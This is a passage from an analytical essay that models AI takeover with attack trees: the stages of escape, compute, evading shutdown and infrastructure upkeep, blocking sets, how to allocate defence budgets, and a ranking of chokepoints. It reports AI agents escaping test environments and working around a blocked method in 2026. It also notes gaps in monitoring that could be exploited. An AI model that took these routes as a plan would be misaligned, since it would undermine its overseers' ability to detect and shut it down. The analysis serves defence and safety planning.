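If defenders improve every stage until the tree gives a probability of one in a million, the total probability is still about 2%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the tree is wrong. Further improvements that affect only the listed branches would make almost no difference.

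Doubt about the argument lowers very high estimates in the same way. With the same two figures, someone whose model gives a 99% chance of takeover should put the chance at about 91%. Correcting an estimate of 3.9% could raise or lower it, since the flaw might be a missing requirement, which would make takeover less likely.

A second argument helps if it does not depend on the first. When physicists examined whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, they made three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous ones fail. They argued first that such a black hole would evaporate. Second, they argued that one that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, in which case the ones that cosmic rays create would already have shown the danger. Third, they argued that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also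 have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Even so, Ord and colleagues thought the collider's safety case needed more work, because nobody had estimated the risk if all the arguments were wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

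### Estimating what a search has missed

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much remains undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing and traces it to Alan Turing's work breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

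The testing tool is a fuzzer, which feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another program and observes how it behaves. *STADS* treats fuzzing as ecologists treat a wildlife survey. Each input belongs to one or more "species", such as the paths an input can take through the program's code.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs and sees 40 different paths, five of them only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%, because each of the five inputs that took those paths would have revealed a new path if it had been run last, and they make up 0.5% of the tests.

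*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error so far, an input that does so would be something new. By the same estimate, the chance that the next input exposes an error is therefore at most about 0.5%.

One could try the same method on takeover routes. Suppose 200 experts each describe one route, and 12 routes are mentioned by only one expert. The chance that the next expert describes a new route is then about 12/200, or 6%. *STADS* cites a proof that this estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n for n observations. With 200 observations, this guarantees only that the typical error is below about 7 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself.

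The experts also have to answer independently. If they have all read the same ten stories and repeat them, every route appears more than once, and the estimate is 0 no matter how many routes exist.

A more serious problem arises when the attacker searches differently from the tester. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. After a million random tests, the tester may correctly estimate that the next random test has almost no chance of finding anything new. But an attacker who reads the code and works out which input causes the failure can trigger it on the first try.

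The amount of searching matters too. At a constant 0.5% chance of discovery per test, 1,000 more tests would find something new more than 99% of the time. In practice the chance falls as fewer undiscovered kinds remain, but an attacker with enough computers can keep searching long after the tester has stopped.

### The flaws that AI found in 2026

The number of newly published software flaws rose sharply in 2026, and Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of flaws, for the year by 13 November. Another count, which was slightly lower for 2026, had 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

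Many of these flaws were in old code. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft published an average of about 100 flaws a month before June and 1,415 in October. People had been searching Microsoft's software for decades, so a forecast based on how many flaws they were still finding each month would have been far too low.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of flaw that people discover, as well as the pace of discovery. This is fairly strong evidence that human lists of weak points can miss more than half of them, at least for single steps in software.

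However, attackers use very few of the new flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similar share for flaws that AI discovered. Attackers were already using one of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft published in October. Most missing leaves do not complete a plan, because a flaw may be in a part of the program that outsiders cannot reach or may give an attacker nothing worth having.

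If 1.4% of flaws were exploited in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400 because the total grew. Counts that use narrower definitions also show an increase. The US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, according to Hinton. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

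The low share is also weak evidence about what a more capable attacker would do. Criminals who already have a working method do not need another, so they would leave most flaws alone even if they could use them. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws a company has already announced and patched than to look for new ones. All these figures also leave out undetected attacks.

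Defenders also gain from the search, because they can repair a flaw once they know about it. Cisco's security researchers, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off when AI has worked through the old code. The list of software flaws would then be more complete than ever, but people would be relying on AI to tell them what it contains.

### Plans that people cannot foresee

If the attacker is superhuman, people may be unable to list every branch of the tree. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Such an agent may do something they never considered.

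One reason a tree may miss branches is that the AI is more intelligent than the people who drew it. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. But an AI system that is less capable than people overall could still surprise them with its plans if it searches among options that people rarely consider.

Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which people would not recognise the plan as a good one even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century might understand how running cold river water over a house's surfaces would cool it, but they would not see that a drawing of an air conditioner showed a way to do the same, because they would not know the facts that make it work. If a superintelligence's plan is like this, asking more experts to draw the tree would not help.

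His related idea of the "nearest unblocked strategy" is that if people close a branch by forbidding an AI's preferred way to reach a goal, but leave the goal unchanged, the AI will tend to choose the most similar way they did not forbid. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when the company erased a message board and they built replacements with a different method. Many unlisted branches will therefore be close to the ones that defenders have just blocked, which gives people some idea of where to look.

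The range of an agent's options depends on its situation. A novice may not foresee a chess program's moves, but knows that the program will not knock over the board. No player, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows the basic strategy at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world, so an AI that seems confined to a simple game may have options outside it.

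### What an unknown plan would still need

Every plan, known or unknown, has to obey physical laws. Computation uses electricity and gives off heat, machines are made of materials that someone or something has to move, and building things takes time. A person from the 11th century could not have predicted the design of an air conditioner, but could have stopped one by cutting its power cable. Defenders may also be able to block a plan they don't understand by controlling something it needs.

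A plan that seems to bypass the whole tree may therefore skip the listed tasks but still need the outcomes that every takeover requires by definition. Suppose the unlisted plan has a 0.2 probability of bypassing four of the stages, but the AI still has to evade shutdown. The total probability is then 11% instead of 23%, or about 7% if the AI also needs somebody to keep the infrastructure running. This is the best answer to Abram Demski's objection, in the debate over *AI 2027*, that a superintelligence would choose a method nobody has listed.

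The reply is limited, however, because physical laws set only a minimum for what a plan needs, and that minimum may be far below what people would expect. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI might one day need much less electricity than a data centre uses today. Existing power stations and computers may already be enough. In a gradual handover, people would supply everything the AI needed without objecting.

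People can also be wrong about the physical limits. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces additional heat, and the true age is more than 100 times greater. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. In both cases, experts who understood most of the physics left a branch out of their calculations.

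The need for energy, matter and time therefore supports keeping an AND gate above unknown plans, but it does not show that any stage under that gate is hard. The difficulty depends on whether people can see when an AI is acquiring what it needs and are able and willing to stop it.

### Choosing a weight for the missing part

Past failures provide the most direct evidence of missing branches, because they include failures from causes that nobody predicted. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. An engineer whose fault tree gives a new dam a one-in-a-million chance of failing should suspect that the tree is missing something.

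No such record exists for takeovers, but analysts could test their trees on smaller events. Before a series of security exercises, they would list the ways an AI agent might escape its test environment, and afterwards they would check how many successful escapes used a listed way. If 5 of 20 successful escapes used an unlisted way, the list would cover three quarters of them. Applying the same share to takeover would raise the 3.9% estimate to 3.9/0.75, or 5.2%. This would be a starting point at best, because the share would come from current agents, and a more capable agent would probably use unlisted ways more often.

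Two teams can also draw the tree separately and use the overlap to estimate how many routes are missing. Suppose one team lists 20 routes, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it may have found about half of all routes, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams listed 25, which would leave about 5 missing. This estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. If some routes are hard for everyone to think of, as some inputs were hard for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers, the true number of missing routes will be higher.

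A count of missing routes gives neither their probability nor their place in the tree. Someone who claims a 0.2 chance of a plan that bypasses the whole tree should explain which stages it avoids and how it could still produce a lasting takeover. Someone who claims the chance is close to zero needs an argument that covers unknown plans, such as that any takeover would have a physical need that people can reliably control. Failing to think of such a plan is weak evidence that none exists, because in the car experiments both students and mechanics underweighted causes missing from the tree they were shown.

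Without any of this evidence, an analyst can still work out how large the missing part would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a government would delay deploying an AI system if the chance of takeover were above 10%. An unlisted plan that bypasses every stage would raise the total from 3.9% to more than 10% if its own chance of success were above about 6%. The government then only has to judge whether the plan's chance of success is above or below that figure.

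## Blocking sets and the defender's budget

Even with an incomplete tree, a defender has to decide what to protect first. Attack trees were meant for this from early on. Schneier's patent on them, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), lists allocating a security budget as one of their uses.

Two lists help with the decision. The first contains the minimal attacks, which are sets of steps that achieve the goal but would fail if any step were removed. The example tree has three, each made up of escaping, acquiring compute, evading shutdown, maintaining infrastructure and taking one of the three routes to decisive power.

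The second list contains the blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of steps whose prevention stops every minimal attack, and which would no longer do so if the defender left out any one of them. The example tree has five:

- Escape
- Compute
- Evading shutdown
- Upkeep of infrastructure
- Routes A, B and C together

Every blocking set shares at least one step with every minimal attack, because an attack that shared none would still work. This gives a quick check on the list. Blocking only Routes A and B does not stop the plan, since the attack through Route C uses neither. Preventing both escape and compute would stop every attack, but the pair is not a blocking set, because preventing either one is enough. Preventing both may still be sensible for a defender who is not sure that either defence will hold.

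### Opposite meanings of "cut set"

Fault-tree writers call a minimal attack a minimal cut set. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), a training presentation, defines cut sets as combinations of basic events that cause the top event. In an attack tree, the top event is the attacker's success, so a cut set is a combination of actions the attacker takes.

In graph theory, a cut set is a set of connections whose removal separates one part of a network from another. On an attack graph like Morgan S's, the defender would remove these connections to separate the AI from its goal, so a cut set in this sense is much closer to a blocking set. One analyst can therefore use "cut set" to mean an attack while another uses it to mean the defence that stops it.

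The other terms vary too. Fault-tree writers call a blocking set a "minimal path set". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses "success sets" for sets that guarantee that the top event cannot happen. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) gives "attack vector", "attack strategy" and "attack" as terms for a combination of steps that achieves the attacker's goal.

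### Finding both lists

Fussell and Vesely proposed the usual method in 1972, according to PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a page from a software manual. The analyst writes the goal in its own row, then replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate all go into the same row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own copy of the row. When only steps remain, the analyst deletes any row that contains every step in another row.

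For the example tree, the first replacement gives one row: escape, compute, evading shutdown, decisive power, upkeep. Decisive power is an OR gate, so the analyst makes three copies of the row, each with a different route to decisive power. These three rows are the minimal attacks.

The analyst finds the blocking sets by swapping the AND and OR gates and repeating the procedure. The swap works because a defender can stop an AND gate by stopping one input, but has to stop every input to an OR gate. The top gate now produces five rows, and the row for decisive power includes all three routes.

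Deleting rows matters when a step appears twice, as the forged badge does in the office example. The intruder passes the turnstile by distracting the guard or using the badge, and passes the door by using the badge or following an employee. Expansion gives four rows, two of which contain the badge and an unnecessary step. Deleting those leaves two minimal attacks, which are using the badge alone or both distracting the guard and following an employee. Each blocking set pairs the badge with either the guard or the employee, so the office has to make its badges hard to forge whichever set it chooses.

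The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Haasl, Roberts and colleagues (1981), applies the method to a tank that could burst if a pump overfills it. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch fails. Two of the five minimal cut sets are single faults, either a faulty tank or a relay that sticks and keeps the pump running. The other three each combine a failed pressure switch with a second fault. The relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst, and the three pairs together account for less than 0.1%.

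Students who try the exercise often miss the relay because they jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch. The handbook advises designers to put AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible, so that no single fault causes disaster. People do the reverse when they hand more functions to AI, because each handover removes a stage from the AND gate at the top of the takeover tree.

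### How long the lists get

The two lists can differ greatly in length. The tree with three ways past each of five stages has 243 minimal attacks but only five blocking sets. A tree that joins ten separate five-step plans with an OR gate has only ten minimal attacks but 5¹⁰ blocking sets, nearly ten million, because the defender can choose which of the five steps to block in each plan.

The number of nodes in a tree is a poor guide to how many attack strategies it has. Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, tested their software on randomly generated trees that included countermeasures. A tree with 28 nodes had 8,191 attack strategies, while one with 500 nodes had 23. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* shows that finding the most damage an attacker can do with a given budget is NP-complete in general, though a bottom-up method is faster if no branches share a step.

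Fault-tree analysts often shorten a long list of cut sets by dropping the least likely ones, as NASA describes. This is reasonable for parts that wear out but riskier against an adversary, because every new defence changes which attack is most promising, and the attacker may turn to one that the analyst dropped.

### Three units of spending

Most defences make a step less likely to succeed without preventing it. Suppose each unit of spending multiplies the targeted step's chance of success by 1/e, or about 0.37, and the defender has three units.

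If the defender spends one unit on blocking each of the three routes to decisive power, each route's chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.11. The chance that at least one works falls from 0.657 to 0.296, and the chance of takeover falls from 3.9% to 1.8%. If the defender instead spends all three units on stopping the AI from evading shutdown, the AI's chance of evading it falls from 0.4 to 0.02, and the chance of takeover falls to 0.2%. Getting to 0.2% by blocking the routes would take nearly ten units.

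Because the stages' probabilities multiply, spending the three units on any of the other single stages, or dividing them among those four stages, would also leave 0.2%. Evading shutdown has the highest Birnbaum importance, but that measures the effect of lowering a probability by a fixed amount. When spending lowers each probability by a fixed proportion, the four stages are equally important.

The choice of stage then depends on price. If a unit of protection against escape cost twice as much as a unit for shutdown, the same budget would buy 1.5 units against escape and leave 0.9%. A defender who was sure of the tree and of this spending rule would put everything into the cheapest of the four stages. Spending on the routes would be better only if a unit there cost less than about a third as much as a unit for that stage.

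But the defender may be wrong about which stages are necessary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI can skip the shutdown stage, for example because people cannot agree to switch it off. With all three units on that stage, the chance of takeover is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.657 × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.021

The 0.2 in the bracket represents the case where the money makes no difference. Even unlimited spending on shutdown would leave about 2.0%. Splitting the three units equally between shutdown and escape leaves only 0.6%.

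| Where the three units go | All stages necessary | 20% chance of skipping shutdown | 20% chance of skipping shutdown, and separately of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 3.9% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| One on each route | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| All on evading shutdown | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| All on escape | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Half on each of those two stages | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

When the defender doubts only the shutdown stage, as in the middle column, spending the whole budget on the escape stage is better than splitting it and leaves a 0.3% risk. Splitting is best when both stages are in doubt, as in the last column, and adds no risk when neither is. It is therefore a hedge with little downside for a defender who cannot tell which column applies.

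The second defence provides insurance only if the AI does not skip both stages for the same reason. If there were a 20% chance that a single plan avoided both stages, the last three rows would all show 4.1%. The second defence should therefore protect a stage that the AI would still need if the first stage turned out to be unnecessary.

### When to concentrate and when to spread

At an OR gate, a defender should usually spread the money across the routes. Spending three units on Route A alone would leave a 3.1% chance of takeover, compared with 1.8% for spending one unit on each route.

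At an AND gate, concentrating the budget on one stage makes sense when that stage is cheap to protect and certain to be necessary. Diminishing returns weaken the case for concentrating. Suppose spending could not bring the chance of evading shutdown below 0.1. The defender would reach that limit with the first 1.4 units and waste the other 1.6, leaving a 1.0% chance of takeover. Spending those 1.6 units on preventing escape instead would bring the chance of takeover back to 0.2%.

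Some defences have the opposite problem and do nothing until the defender has spent a minimum amount. A team that can investigate alerts only during office hours may be of little use against an AI that works at night. If three units of budget would pay for either one complete defence or three unfinished ones, the complete one is better, even though the defender might choose the wrong stage to protect.

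### An attacker who can see the defences

These calculations take the attacker's behaviour as given, but a real attacker may look at the defences before choosing how to attack. *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) combines game theory with reliability analysis to find the best investments against deliberate attacks. The attacker can defeat a series system by breaking any one component, which corresponds to an OR gate, but must break every component to defeat a parallel system, which corresponds to an AND gate.

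Suppose an attacker can see the defences and gets one try at an OR gate with three routes, whose chances of success are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the defender spends one unit on each route, the chances fall to 0.18, 0.11 and 0.04, and the attacker takes the first.

The defender does better by lowering the most promising route's chance of success until it equals the next highest, then lowering those two together, and so on. Spending three units this way brings all three routes down to 0.09, about half the chance that equal spending would leave. More than half the budget goes to the weakest route and only a tenth of a unit to the strongest. Seeing everything no longer helps the attacker, because no route is better than the others.

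At an AND gate, seeing the defences may help the attacker decide whether to start, but it does not help the attacker avoid them, because the plan needs every stage. A visibly strong shutdown procedure could persuade a cautious AI to give up, or to wait until the procedure has weakened. A hidden monitor does not deter an AI from trying, but it is more likely to catch one that does.

### Waiting for the first attack

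A defender who does not know which attack route is weakest can wait for the attacker to use it and then block it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models when this is worthwhile. In the model, a defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats, each of which can be blocked by buying a defence. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheapest, while the attacker knows exactly. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and each success costs the defender $25,000.

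If the defender has to buy everything at the start, it is best to buy 11 defences when the order of the attacks is certain and 12 when it is moderately uncertain. When the order is very uncertain, it is best to buy none, because the defender has so little idea where to spend that accepting the losses is cheaper. Attacks then occur in every round.

A defender who can add defences later does better than one who cannot. Under moderate uncertainty, this defender starts with nine defences. Attacks occur in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because the defender spends a smaller share of the money on defences that nobody would have tested. Under high uncertainty, the defender starts with seven defences, and attacks occur in about 16% of rounds instead of all of them.

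In this model the defender loses 2.5% of the asset with each successful attack, but after a successful takeover nobody would be able to make repairs. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for stages whose failure leaves other stages intact. For example, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, the company could still shut them down. Böhme and Moore also point out that their defender ignores harm to others, so a private company may find it profitable to wait longer than the public would want.

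*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes an algorithm whose choice of defences depends on the budget. With a very small budget, it patches the server that carries the most risk. As the budget grows, it blocks attacks as early as it can, and eventually buys several protections against the same flaw. If an early defence fails, later ones can still stop the attack. But the early stages of a takeover are the ones that an AI already at work in the economy is most likely to skip, so a defender can't rely on stopping every plan at the start.

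### Choosing countermeasures from a tree

An attack-defence tree shows the defender's countermeasures next to the steps they counter, and may show how the attacker could defeat a countermeasure. Kordy and Wideł use such a tree to choose countermeasures within a budget. Their software lists the attacks, finds the smallest sets of countermeasures that stop each one, and then picks which to buy using integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method for yes-or-no choices.

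The user chooses whether the countermeasures should stop as many attacks as possible, limit the damage from the worst attack left open, or make the cheapest remaining attack as expensive as possible. The 2017 version assumes that no action appears twice in the tree and that attack steps and countermeasures always work.

In their example, Bob has 50 minutes to learn how to protect the password to his computer. Learning to encrypt the disk with a password takes 20 minutes, or 30 with a key file. Security training takes 25 minutes, and learning to choose a password that resists cracking takes 60. The software recommends the training and disk encryption with a password, which together stop all four attacks on its list.

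But the tree contains a fifth attack, guessing the password, for which it shows no countermeasure. Wideł (2019) explains in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees* that the list omits attacks no countermeasure can stop. A perfect score therefore means that Bob has stopped every attack he could, but someone may still guess his password. A takeover tree needs a separate count of attacks with no known countermeasure, since these may be the most important.

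Wideł also describes a version in which each countermeasure has some probability of failing. According to the review *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023), the version of the method in *Exploiting attack–defense trees to find an optimal set of countermeasures* (Fila and Widel, 2020) covers actions that contribute to several attacks and countermeasures that stop several attacks. Analysing takeover trees requires this because their plans share many steps.

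### A worked case: the electricity meter

Kordy, now publishing as Fila, and Wideł tested the method on a more realistic problem in *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*. In their scenario, a student wants his meter to record less electricity than he uses. He might reprogram the meter himself, get a technician to do it, or take a job with the electricity company. The company can buy eight countermeasures. The tree has 68 nodes and 33 attacks.

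| Budget | Attacks stopped, when the aim is to stop the most | Cheapest attack left, when the aim is to raise its cost |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 29 of 33 | €14 |
| €30,000 | 31 of 33 | €14 |
| €40,000 | 33 of 33 | none left |

The two aims lead to different purchases on a €20,000 budget. A company that wants to stop the most attacks should require authentication before anyone changes the meter's settings, which leaves only attacks that go through a technician. A company that wants to make attacks expensive should limit what outsiders can learn about its staff, which leaves only attacks in which the student reprograms the meter himself.

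The number of attacks stopped can be a misleading measure of a defence. With no countermeasures, the student's best attack has a 64% chance of success, based on Fila and Wideł's probabilities for its steps. Buying countermeasures that stop 29 of the 33 attacks lowers the best chance only to 41%, because one of the remaining four is still fairly good. Stopping two more lowers it to 10%.

Thorough background checks on new employees, which cost €320, are in the best package for every budget and both aims. They are the cheapest of the eight countermeasures, and they help in several parts of the tree because the student might join the company either to learn about its technicians or to become one. A defence against AI takeover that was also cheap and helped in several parts of the tree would be well worth buying.

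The method's inputs are the opinions of seven people with backgrounds similar to the student's, who each spent about an hour estimating the difficulty of every step. The two researchers settled most of the disagreements. Fila and Wideł call such numbers highly disputable and recommend using the trees alongside practical security tests.

### Moving the attacker elsewhere

The meter study describes a mild case of displacement, in which a defence changes the attacker's method without ending the attack. Böhme and Moore describe a costlier case, which followed British banks' replacement of signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using copied cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in which the card was not present rose far more than the banks had forecast.

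Displacement can hide the failure of a defence. Suppose an AI gets one try at escaping, either by copying its weights, which has a 0.5 chance of success, or by running a rogue deployment inside the company, which has a 0.4 chance. If the company spends heavily and cuts the chance of copying to 0.05, the AI chooses the rogue deployment. The company's tests of weight security then show a tenfold improvement, but the chance of takeover falls only from 3.9% to 3.2%.

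Displacing an attacker from one route to another can help the defender. An attacker who moves is usually taking its second choice, which may be slower, more expensive or easier to detect. A defender can even plan for displacement by leaving the best-monitored route slightly easier than the others. Displacement is dangerous when it moves the attacker to a route that nobody is monitoring.

A blocked attacker may move to another organisation. Böhme and Moore note that people who run networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the most careless internet providers, and move to others only when those providers clean up or shut down. Strict controls at one AI company would do nothing about a rival's less controlled model, though they would not push the company's own model into the rival's laboratory. Developers who compete on speed might also move risky work to wherever the rules are weakest.

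### Ranking the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage that many plans pass through and that defenders might control. The best one to fund would be necessary for nearly every plan, cheap to protect and hard to get around. Nobody has the figures to calculate a ranking of chokepoints for AI takeover, but the evidence on each stage supports a rough order.

| Chokepoint | Evidence that defending it works | Where the AI might turn instead |
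|---|---|---|
| Detection and shutdown | METR found that the agents of early 2026 could not sustain a large rogue deployment against a determined company | Roles that people are unwilling to switch off |
| Large-scale compute | The largest models need data centres, and millions of hijacked household devices would replace only a small fraction of one | Computers it has permission to use |
| Escape from the developer | Mixed: models broke out of several test environments in 2026, some with safeguards reduced for the test | A rogue deployment inside the company |
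| The move into the physical world | Arguments, but no tests | Machines that people have already automated |
| Upkeep of infrastructure | No direct measurements | Workers who are paid, threatened or deceived |

Detection and shutdown come first in the budget because every plan needs something with the AI's goals to keep running, and this stage has the best evidence. Some improvements also look cheap, such as extending Anthropic's monitors to the notes that METR's researcher kept while acting as a misbehaving AI. The July incident at OpenAI suggests that a good part of the money should go to people who can interpret an alert and have the authority to act on it.

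Restricting compute is a good second defence against plans in which the AI leaves its developer, because large quantities of chips and electricity are hard to conceal. It gives little protection against an AI that stays on its developer's machines. Defences against escape, by contrast, can also restrict what an AI does inside the company, if the company builds them to watch for both.

The move into the physical world could rank higher in the table. Several routes to decisive power depend on it, so one set of controls on automated factories, weapons and laboratories might weaken them all. It ranks below escape only because nobody has tested such controls against an AI. Upkeep ranks last because people control it by refusing to cooperate, and they can refuse only if they know what is happening.

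The order could easily change with better numbers. In the three-unit example, protecting the routes is better than putting everything into shutdown once the chance of skipping shutdown exceeds about 23%. Nobody has measured that chance, and it probably rises as people come to depend on AI.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of money lowers the AI's chance at any stage, or when further spending stops helping. The factor of 1/e is invented, like the tree's probabilities. Buying one defence may also make another cheaper or more expensive, which Böhme and Moore allow for in their model. For instance, an AI company that keeps good records of what its agents do should find both monitoring and shutdown cheaper, but nobody has published figures for the saving.

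A company could measure some of these numbers by having a team play a misbehaving AI before and after it pays for a new defence, and recording the cost, the team's success rate and the method the team switches to. METR's exercise at Anthropic provides the "before" results. Repeating it with monitors that cover the notes would show how well that one improvement works against human attackers, and whether they just switch to another method.
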